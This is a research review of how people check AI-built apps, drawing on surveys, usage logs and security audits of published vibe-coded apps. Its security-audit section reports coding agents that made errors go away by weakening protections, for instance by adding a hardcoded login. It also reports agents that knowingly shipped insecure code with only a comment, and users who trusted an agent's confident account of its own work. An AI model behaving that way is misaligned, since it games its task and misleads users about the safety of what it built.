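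Before approving an app, participants had to try each core function on a checklist and mark it as passed or failed. This is much more thorough than just running the app to see whether it works. Twenty participants preferred the app from AppLooper, and three preferred the other one. Sixteen trusted the AppLooper version more, and three trusted it less.

But He and colleagues measured preference and trust, and didn't plant faults to see how many of them participants would catch. The AppLooper apps may have been better, and so deserved more trust. Participants could also see which agents had worked on each app, so some may have trusted AppLooper more just because they knew it had done more checks.

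One case shows why the app owner's judgment still matters. A participant who had asked for a research-news app wanted to know why it recommended no sample articles. The coding agent revised the app, and another agent confirmed that it now showed two articles, both labelled as made-up examples. The system marked the request as satisfied, but the participant sent the app back for more work.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given non-programmers a running AI-built app with known faults and counted how many they found. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes close in its design. Its participants ask an agent to write a function, and the researchers control whether the function has a defect and whether the supplied checks reveal it. However, the participants work with Python code, and to find defects the checks miss, they have to inspect the code, think through the requirements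 or run extra tests.

A similar experiment for non-programmers could plant faults like those in *FlowCheck*, as long as each fault shows up when someone uses the app. It would also need some correct apps, to identify participants who reject every app. Comparing a group that used the app with one that read only the AI's description of it would also show whether the teacher's success came from running the software or from her 56 hours of joint testing with a specialist.

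## What users report and what usage records show

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the task and says when it ends, but people working on their own projects decide whether to check a program and when to stop. Researchers study those decisions by asking users what they do or by analysing records from the users' tools. Both methods can cover far more people than most experiments do, but researchers can rarely tell from them which programs were wrong.

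### What vibe coders say they do

For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders in early 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and had equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers, based on how people described their own background. Each person rated a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median ratings:

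| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carefully tests or reviews code before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Runs code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Responds to an error with a new prompt instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
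| Sometimes gives up on debugging because the code is too hard to understand | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differed significantly only on the last two statements. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error with another prompt, and more likely than either of the other groups to give up on code they couldn't understand.

The first two rows can both be true, even though running code once is not careful testing. One person can do both, and someone who clicks through a new app for two minutes may count that as a careful test. The medians also don't show some of the variation in answers. Most non-developers disagreed that they run code without checking it first, but the spread of answers implies that about a quarter agreed.

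The researchers also asked how often people check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do, and about 45% of novices said they often do. The only people who answered "never" were non-developers. These answers don't show what each person counts as a check. Three-quarters of the sample used ChatGPT, and only about a third built web or mobile apps, so many respondents may have run their code without a live preview.

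### The practices behind the statements

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) extracted 518 descriptions of behaviour from 101 blogs, forums and articles. In the 132 descriptions that concerned quality checks, people skipped the checks in 36%, tested or edited the code by hand in 29%, trusted the code without checking in 18%, and asked the AI to check its own work in 10%. Only two descriptions (2%) were of a run-and-see check.

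That 2% is misleading because the categories overlap. Fawzy and colleagues defined skipped checks as bypassing structured testing and relying only on whether the code ran, which is very close to a run-and-see check. They also defined run-and-see as including treating a successful run as proof that the code was correct. The later survey statement mentions only running the code, so people who agreed with it may also have checked in other ways.

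The review is better evidence of which habits exist than of how common they are. The 36% is a share of descriptions, not of vibe coders, and one source could supply several descriptions, including a journalist's remarks about other people. The researchers were also looking for accounts of vibe coding with little or no testing, and they left out those of experienced developers who supervised the AI closely.

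### Who checks more often

Professionals might check more because of their training, their habits or the kind of software they build. To separate some of these influences, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher answer change with one factor while the others stay the same. The factors were experience group, weekly hours of vibe coding, how long the person had been vibe coding, and how much they coded each week without it.

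With all of these factors in the model, experience group no longer significantly predicted how often people checked, but independent coding did. Each step up the scale of independent coding was associated with 15% higher odds of more frequent checking (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31), so five steps would roughly double the odds. Hours of vibe coding had almost no association with checking (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.25), so there is little reason to expect people to check more just because they vibe code more.

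Professional experience may still matter. Coding without AI is a large part of what distinguishes the groups, since about half of professionals did it for at least 11 hours a week, while 46% of non-developers never did. The odds ratio for professionals compared with non-developers was 1.40, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.34, so a large difference between them remains possible. The group labels were also unreliable, which makes them weaker predictors. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match, 26% had put themselves in a different group four weeks earlier.

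The result for independent coding was barely significant, and it was one of 15 estimates across three models. People who code without AI may also have more to lose from a fault. More than two-thirds of professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with just over a quarter of non-developers, and the model didn't include this difference.

### Distrust, careful reading and accepted bugs

Many developers use AI tools without trusting them. In the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI coding tools or planned to. *From Prompting to Verification* reports that only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, and Fawzy and colleagues report that about 46% distrusted it. Using a tool you distrust can be sensible if you check what it produces. But people may know about the risk and still not check well enough, as happened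 with Virk and Liu's participants.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about how they check AI-written code. The most common method was running it and looking at the output (73.3%), followed by tracing the logic mentally (66.4%). Far fewer used unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program (26.7%), or asked a colleague to review the code (20.7%). A quarter said they read every line before running the code. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away.

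Of the 116 respondents, 115 (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because four in five respondents used AI several times a day, and anyone who accepts that much code will probably accept a bug eventually. More informatively, 78.5% said it had happened more than once or twice. Latif and colleagues give no comparable figure for code that people wrote themselves.

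People who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (rank correlation −0.53). Careful readers were also less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68), and people who accepted code for that reason reported more bugs (0.66).

Reading may well have prevented some of those bugs, but the survey can't show that it did. People reported their habits and bugs in the same questionnaire, so a third factor could explain the link. Latif and colleagues suggest general conscientiousness, since a conscientious developer may also test more and write clearer prompts. Heavy users may accept more bugs because they accept more code and have less time to read each piece. People who think of themselves as careful may also forget their lapses.

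Another bias could hide part of the relationship, because people could report only the bugs they knew about. Someone who rarely looks closely may have accepted many more. Even so, the correlation fits the experiments described earlier, in which reading the code exposed faults that an ordinary run did not.

The share of people who read every line also rose sharply at about eight years of programming experience. About one in ten people with up to seven years of experience read every line, compared with 50% of those with eight to 15 years and 53% of those with more. The last two groups contained only 26 and 15 people, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

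### What developers did when someone watched

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Three read every generated file before running anything. Two others did not read the code and checked the app almost entirely through its interface.

Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the app. The two who had checked the app through its interface couldn't find the relevant code, nor could a third. Those who had written the critical parts themselves went straight to the right file. So did two who had typed almost none of the code but whose teams had given the agent standard instructions on how to organise it. This tested whether developers understood the code, so it doesn't show that those who relied on the interface missed more faults. But they would probably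 have found it harder to fix any they noticed.

Some people accepted code they doubted. One developer explained that AI providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and said, "If I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted." He planned to fix any bugs later. If the code is wrong, this is over-reliance by the usual definition, although he accepted it to avoid wasting money already spent, not out of misplaced trust. Making faults easier to see wouldn't necessarily change such a decision.

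Trusting the AI's own account was also a problem. One survey respondent reported merging a change after a quick skim because the model had listed the unusual cases the code supposedly handled. The respondent wrote that the model's confident tone had taken the place of their own review.

Developers in both parts of the study described faults that passed a quick demonstration, including outdated software packages, a mismatch between two parts of an app that exchanged data, and a fix that silently turned off the checks on user input. Latif and colleagues conclude that running the code could not expose such faults. That is too strong for the disabled checks, because anyone who typed an invalid entry would see the app accept it, although a demonstration with only valid entries would miss the problem.

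### Artifacts and questions in the chat

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) studied what people wrote in 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot, all from one week in January 2026 and all with several exchanges. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to detect 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. Claude produced an artifact in 12.3% of the conversations. Anthropic's use of "artifact" covers documents as well as runnable artifacts.

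| Behaviour | With artifacts | Without artifacts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Gives examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Refines the result | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |

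(The differences are Anthropic's, and two are a tenth of a point off because of rounding.)

When Claude made an artifact, users gave more direction but were less likely to show the three behaviours that involve evaluating its work. With samples of 1,209 and 8,621 conversations, none of the three drops is likely to be due to chance. Fact-checking had the largest relative drop, about 40%, although it was rare without artifacts too. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reported that only 3.1% of users were likely to question an artifact, but 3.1 percentage points was the size of the drop in questioning.

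Anthropic suggests that people may treat polished work as finished. That would fit Panko's account of spreadsheet users who were most confident in long, well-formatted spreadsheets. But Anthropic's index didn't compare polished and plain versions of the same work, so polish is only one possible explanation.

The tasks may account for part of the difference. Someone making a puzzle game has fewer facts to check than someone asking for medical information. Users who made artifacts also explained their goals and gave examples more often, so the AI may have been missing less context. Anthropic did not compare similar requests with and without an artifact, which it would need to do to separate these effects from the effect of polish.

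Differences in how often people refined the result don't explain why they identified missing context less often in artifact conversations. People identified missing context in 22.8% of conversations where they refined the result and 5.7% of those where they didn't. They refined artifacts more often than other output, so on those rates alone, they should have identified missing context in about 21.8% of artifact conversations. The actual figure was 15.8%, and this six-point shortfall is slightly larger than the published difference.

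Refining an artifact may also involve checking it. For example, the owner of the Gather app might try the preview on a phone and write back that the menu covers the reservation button. A classifier could count that message as refinement but not as fact-checking, questioning the reasoning or identifying missing context.

Anthropic also notes that users may test artifacts in ways it could not observe, such as running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. A person who opens an app, tries every button and finds nothing wrong may not mention it in the chat. Separate results for documents and apps would help explain the drop, but Anthropic did not publish them. If polish lowers scrutiny, the drop should appear for both, but if people are testing the software instead of discussing it, the drop should be larger for apps.

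### Checks that happen after acceptance

An older study shows that a simple record of clicks can miss much of the checking users do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) observed 21 people at a large organisation as they programmed with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. After a task of up to 20 minutes, each person watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

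Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity. Running and debugging code had a separate label, so the total time spent checking was probably higher. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and current agents write whole programs instead of short suggestions, so the percentage may not apply to today's tools.

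Mozannar and colleagues found that people sometimes accepted a Copilot suggestion before verifying it, either to see it with normal colour highlighting or to find out what Copilot would add next. In 53.2% of these cases, they verified it immediately afterwards. Counting this later checking raised the average verification time for these suggestions from about three seconds to 15.

People later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before verifying them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. This difference would not be visible in a log that recorded only acceptances. Artifact users may similarly postpone their checks until the app is running, although Mozannar and colleagues' participants were programmers and couldn't judge a suggestion by clicking buttons.

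The time a check takes also affects how often people make it. *How programmers interact with AI assistants* (Polikarpova, 2023) describes Liang and colleagues' survey of 410 developers, in which the use of each checking method was related to how much time it took. Some users with a preview may therefore question the AI less in the chat because trying the app is quicker, much as some LEAP participants read less code.

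### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents produce a more direct record of one kind of review. Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve its actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so approving nearly all of them wasn't necessarily careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50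 or more requests.

This is unusually strong evidence because Anthropic knew which command each tester should have refused. But the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users were much less likely to approve Claude's plans than its commands, and rejected 39% of the plans. One reason may be that a plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, while someone who doesn't program may not understand a command. Plans also appear less often, so people may have more patience for them. The 39% doesn't measure how often users caught errors, because they can also reject a sound plan after changing their minds.

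Other records suggest that people focus on what the software should do and leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who leaves the implementation to the agent can still check the finished app against the plan, but may know little about the choices that could cause a silent failure.

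People also approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that part of the change may also come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

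None of these figures measures how well users check the finished program. Someone might approve every command without reading it and then test the app for an hour.

### Comparing the answers with the records

In both the surveys and the records, people with less relevant knowledge were more likely to give up. In the 400,000 sessions, a model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Non-developers in *From Prompting to Verification* also said they sometimes gave up on debugging. Novices and non-developers are different groups, however. Anthropic would rate an experienced engineer as a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language, and an accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce as an expert.

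Both also suggest that a person's job title is less informative than their relevant knowledge or practice. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The gap between levels of expertise was larger. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and people rated intermediate or higher did so 28% to 33% of the time. But the model judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, so requesting more checks could both raise a user's rating and produce more evidence of success. That would account for some of the relationship.

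The clearest conflict is that survey respondents said they check code carefully, yet the testers rarely refused a dangerous command. Some respondents may have exaggerated, since most people know they ought to check. But the tasks also differed. The survey asked about checking code before use, while the testers had to notice one bad command among many routine requests. A professional could honestly say they always check a finished program and still approve a dangerous command while it is being built.

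Surveys and usage records also both miss faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and there is supporting evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Suppose the app files every reservation under the wrong workshop, but Gather's owner sees the confirmation message, tells the agent that everything works and publishes the app. The session could count as a verified success, and the owner would not yet know of a bug to report in a survey.

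## Security audits and failures of published apps

Owners can't report faults they haven't noticed, so security researchers audit apps that are already online. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, change or do things they shouldn't be able to. Audits rarely cover ordinary mistakes, such as misfiled reservations, but they show what was wrong with apps that their owners thought were good enough to publish.

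### An audit of 200 live apps

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng searched GitHub for traces that coding agents leave behind, such as a settings folder from Claude Code or a line in a web page that names Lovable as its author. They found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials, very small or very large projects and those with little documentation, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 apps that an AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the saved changes and written at least 90% of the lines. These apps had a median of 8,254 lines of code and just over eight days between the first and last change.

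About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers chose 200 of these live apps at random. Two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice, using two sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 alerts. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced reduced these to 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live app, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each one independently and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

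About 44% of the 2,125 candidates failed the later checks. An owner who asks an AI agent for a security audit gets a list closer to the unfiltered one, and may not know which alerts to dismiss.

The audit probably missed few vulnerabilities. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the audit's results and found nothing new. Because the sample was small, the audit could still have missed something in up to about 15% of all the apps.

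Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities Critical or High, the top two of four levels. Apps with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged about 12 vulnerabilities, while those with up to 5,000 lines averaged about two. But the small apps had more vulnerabilities relative to their size, so an owner can't assume that a short program is safe.

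### Would a preview have shown the flaws?

Deng, Fan and Meng didn't test whether owners could have noticed the vulnerabilities by running their apps. For the six most common types, the answer depends largely on whether the owner would have tried to misuse the app:

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of apps | Would running the app show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | People can see or change things they shouldn't | 64.0% | Sometimes, from a second account or when signed out |
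| Injection | The app treats text from a visitor as part of its own code | 54.0% | Only if someone enters unusual text |
| Authentication failures | The app doesn't properly check who someone is | 51.5% | Sometimes, for example by trying a wrong password |
| Cryptographic failures | The app protects secrets weakly or not at all | 36.5% | Almost never |
| Security misconfiguration | The app or its server has unsafe settings | 36.5% | Rarely |
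| Supply chain failures | The app uses packages with known flaws, or its published files contain secrets | 28.0% | Almost never |

One app let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because its sign-in code didn't check passwords and only contained a note to add that later. An owner who always typed the correct password would have seen a normal sign-in, but trying a wrong one once would have exposed the flaw.

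Another app stored the keys to users' accounts in the browser after encoding them with base64, which it treated as encryption even though anyone can reverse it. The flaw had no visible effect, so the owner could have used the app for years without noticing.

Access control is harder to judge from the screen than it seems. About 77% of these flaws were in the backend, the part of an app that runs on a server. For example, a page may hide its Delete button from ordinary visitors while the server still accepts deletion requests from them. An owner who sees that the button is gone could reasonably but wrongly conclude that visitors can't delete anything.

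### How the flaws got in

The researchers read the code, comments and history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into three classes. Knowledge defects, where the user or the agent failed to recognise a security requirement, accounted for 63.4%. In most of these cases, the app broke an unstated rule, such as one requiring permission checks on the server. In others, the agent left a necessary step to a user who didn't know about it. One agent saved database backups in the project folder, and the user published the whole folder, including people's names and email addresses.

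Objective defects, where getting the app to work took priority over security, accounted for 23.1% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. Many were shortcuts that would have been acceptable in a demonstration, but 100 vulnerabilities arose when an agent removed an error by weakening a protection. In one app, for example, sign-in failed and the agent added a second way to sign in, with a fixed username and password written into the code.

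Checking an app by running it can contribute to this kind of flaw. If an owner asks the agent to fix an error in the preview and the agent removes the protection that caused it, the app becomes less secure, but the preview works and the owner is more satisfied. The project histories don't show how often this happened, because an agent can also remove a protection after hitting an error in its own tests.

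The remaining 13.5% were memory defects, in which the agent lost track of a security task or applied a protection in only some of the places that needed it. One agent added an access check for a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. The forgotten password check was also a memory defect.

A few vulnerabilities came from code the AI had made up. One app called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling let it keep running without effective encryption. Deng, Fan and Meng point out that most invented code breaks something visible, so people fix it. The invented code that reaches published apps mostly causes no obvious trouble. Bertolino and Strigini described the same pattern for debugging in general.

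### What the 91% can't tell us

The audit doesn't show whether the owners checked their apps. A project's history records changes to the code but not what someone tried in a preview. The owner of a vulnerable app may have skipped testing, tested for a week from one account, or known about the flaw and published anyway. To find out how often users' checks fail, researchers would have to record what owners did before publishing, or at least ask them.

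The study also doesn't show that people would have written safer apps. Broken access control affected 64% of the vibe-coded apps and 3.74% of the applications in data from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security problems, but the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly because the methods differ so much. A fair comparison would put human-written apps of similar size, age and purpose through the same four AI audits and live tests. Many of the human-written apps would probably have vulnerabilities too.

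The sample is also limited to open-source projects built with Claude Code or Lovable. Many people who build an app in a chat window never publish its code, and their apps could be better or worse. These builders may know less about security than people who use GitHub, but strangers also can't search their code for mistakes. The main findings were similar for the Claude Code and Lovable projects, which is some evidence that they don't depend on one tool.

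### Asking for a more secure app

The researchers tested whether better instructions would help by choosing 70 of the vulnerabilities and restoring each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the vulnerability came back. The basic set-up used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short prompt of the kind a beginner might write. Each of the other set-ups changed one thing. The researchers ran each set-up three times per vulnerability, for 210 runs per set-up.

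| Change to the basic set-up | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| No change | 25.7% |
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

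Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production cut the rate by more than half. Asking it to review its changes made almost no difference, although vibe coders in *From Prompting to Verification* commonly said they ask the AI to find its own mistakes. Detailed technical instructions made things worse. The researchers think the agent followed the instructions too literally and relied less on its own judgment about security.

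In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. Users who check only the preview won't see comments in the code.

The 25.7% rate for the basic set-up doesn't show that newer agents avoid three-quarters of these flaws, because the researchers chose flaws that had already occurred, and some wouldn't have recurred even with the original agent. Identical runs gave different results for 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up. A run could also avoid the original flaw but introduce another, which the test didn't count.

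In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 build six apps, including a blog, a shop and an admin dashboard, from plain descriptions, then rebuild each one with a list of general security requirements added to the same description. Andročec examined all 12 apps with automatic scanners and by hand, and confirmed 75 of 85 suspected problems.

The apps built without the requirements had 51 confirmed findings, compared with 24 in those built with them. All 13 findings rated Critical or High were in the first group. Both versions of each app had the described features and passed basic tests of them, so someone trying both in a preview would have had little reason to prefer the safer one.

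The most severe problem was an account takeover flaw that only manual testing found. A task-management app created its sign-in tokens, which prove who a user is, with a secret written into its code, so anyone who knew the secret could forge a token and take over any account. The scanners' most severe alert, for SQL injection, was false.

The security requirements reduced the number of findings in all six apps. If the requirements had no effect, all six differences would be in the same direction about one time in 32. But Andročec generated each version only once and was the only person to judge which findings were real and how serious they were, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

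A much larger follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), tested 400 apps that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI built from 100 descriptions, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported about 20 findings per app without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. Severe findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54, but severe warnings about the packages they depended on rose from 198 to 344, so the total number of severe findings increased.

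The agents responded to the security paragraph by installing about twice as many packages, often adding sign-in packages to apps that had no user accounts. Most of the extra warnings concerned a few packages, and apps that used alternatives with the same functions had no severe warnings. This suggests users could avoid much of the problem by naming suitable packages, but non-programmers are unlikely to know which ones.

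Andročec did not confirm the findings in this larger experiment, so they are not all real vulnerabilities. Still, 386 of the 400 apps built and started, and scanners reported at least three findings in every app. Knowing whether an app starts is therefore almost no help in predicting what a scanner will find in it.

Benchmarks also show that working code is often insecure. Andročec cites BaxBench, from 2025, in which attacks succeeded against about half of each AI model's working programs. In SusVibes, the benchmark behind *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, agents add features to existing projects. In the latest result Andročec cites, the strongest agent's solutions were secure in 11.8% of 186 tasks, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. Security requirements may help more with new apps because the agent is still choosing how sign-in, storage and permissions will work.

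### The Lovable database flaw

Some published apps show each user the right information on every page but leave the underlying data open to anyone. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this flaw in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports that the flaw exposed the email addresses of about 500 users.

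Like many Lovable apps at the time, Linkable kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The page in a visitor's browser requests records directly from the database, using a key that Supabase intentionally makes public and every visitor receives. Row-level security is supposed to protect the data through database rules that determine which rows each person can read or change. In a shop, for example, a rule might let customers read only their own orders.

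Linkable's database had no rule limiting which records a visitor could read. The page requested only the records it needed, so visitors saw nothing wrong, but the database would send the whole table to anyone who requested it directly.

Testing with a second account would expose the fault in Gather's reservations but might not reveal this one, because the page would request and show only that account's records. To find this fault, the owner would have to know that the database is separate from the page, and then check the database's rules or test it directly.

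Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from a showcase of Lovable apps and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed exposed data elsewhere in the apps.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a database had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. A month later, Linkable restricted what signed-in users could see but still gave full access to people who hadn't signed in. A scan that passes a faulty rule could give owners false confidence, although nobody measured whether it did.

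The flaw entered the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757 on 30 May 2025. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the record, and NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry, notes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. But many customers chose Lovable because they can't program, and the preview didn't show them that a rule was missing.

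Exposed databases remained common in 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Crissy Field and the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't signed in. Many of those records may be meant for the public, such as a shop's product listings, but 7,403 of the apps exposed email addresses. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, adds that an automatic classifier marked roughly 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive data such as passport scans and private messages.

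That is about 12% of the apps that used Supabase, which is close to the 10.3% in Palmer's scan, but the samples and methods were too different to show whether the problem had changed. Crissy Field didn't need access to the apps' code, so its study also covers apps that aren't open source. However, the study looked for only one kind of flaw and left out apps that use Lovable's own built-in database.

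The problem isn't limited to Lovable. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the security firm UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password, and that more than half contained personal data. UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page advertising a scanning service, Supabase stopped exposing new tables this way by default on 30 October 2026, but existing tables keep their old settings. The change protects owners of new apps even if they never check, but owners of older apps still have to find the problem themselves.

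### Moltbook and the limits of a quick fix

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the same missing database rules within minutes, according to its report *Hacking Moltbook*. The database exposed private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let a stranger take over any agent's account. Some of the messages contained keys to other services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

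Moltbook's maintainer responded quickly but needed four rounds of fixes. The first protected the tables that Wiz had reported, and the second covered private messages and some other tables. Wiz then found that anyone could still change posts and tested this by editing one. After the third fix blocked that, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. The fourth fix secured those tables a little under three hours after the first report.

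A maintainer who retested only the reported problem would have declared Moltbook safe after the first round. The site could look normal to its users throughout, and even a complete repair would not change how its pages looked. The maintainer relied on outside experts to say when the work was finished.

Popularity doesn't reliably expose such flaws either. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app for creating exams and managing grades that had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 flaws in it, six of them critical, and said that the data of more than 18,000 users was exposed. Some of the app's access checks were reversed. Thousands of ordinary visits, like the owner's tests, may never trigger such a flaw.

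### When the code isn't the problem

An app can also expose private data because of how its owner shared it. In November 2026, the security firm Claroc reported 35,578 live apps that anyone could open without signing in. They were made with Grok's Build mode, which turns prompts into apps and publishes them from the same chat. Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026) notes that many were harmless, but others contained a hospital's staff roster or a clinical briefing about a patient in intensive care. The exposed material included internal data from more than 30 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

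Default settings can cause the same problem. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had listed many of the apps. Axios confirmed several of the exposures itself.

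Many people publish an app so that strangers can use it, so the number of public apps is a poor measure of mistakes. About 1.3% of the items Red Access found contained sensitive company data. Even in those cases, reading the code carefully and testing every button might not have revealed a problem, because the program could work correctly and still be open to the wrong people. Unlike the missing database rule, public access is something a non-programmer can check in a few seconds by opening the app's link in a private browser window without signing in.

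## Trials of interfaces designed to help people check

Opening an app's link in a private window is a useful check because it takes seconds and the owner knows what should happen. Most faults are harder to check for, so researchers and companies have designed interfaces that let users state what they expect, approve examples, or look at evidence gathered by an AI. Few have measured whether these interfaces help people catch more errors.

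### Pointing at what should change

*FlowCheck*, which also catalogued silent failures, describes a tool that lets users state their expectations by clicking on their app. To check a shop's Add button, the owner opens the shop in the tool, selects the button, and then selects the number that shows how many items are in the cart. These choices fill in a template of the form "When I take [action], these update: [component]". FlowCheck converts the result into a constraint, a rule it can test against the code:

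P(w(cartCount) | A(addButton)) = 1

Here A(addButton) is the action of pressing Add, and w(cartCount) means the program writes a value to the cart count. The notation comes from probability, but the tool currently handles only the values 1, which means the count must update every time, and 0, which means it must never update.

FlowCheck tests the rule with CodeQL, which turns source code into a searchable database. FlowCheck finds the function that runs when someone presses Add, then searches it for paths that update the count and paths that end without updating it. The rule passes if there is at least one path of the first kind and none of the second.

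The second search can expose faults that a few tries would miss. In one of the study's test apps, modelled on Airbnb, the total price updated only for bookings of up to four guests. An owner who tried a booking for two would see nothing wrong. With FlowCheck, the owner only has to state that the total should update, without having to suspect a problem with five guests.

Users can also require that a value depends on a particular input, that data is still there after a reload, or that an action leaves something unchanged. For the shop that never applied the discount to the total, the rule would be that pressing Apply updates the total using the promotional code.

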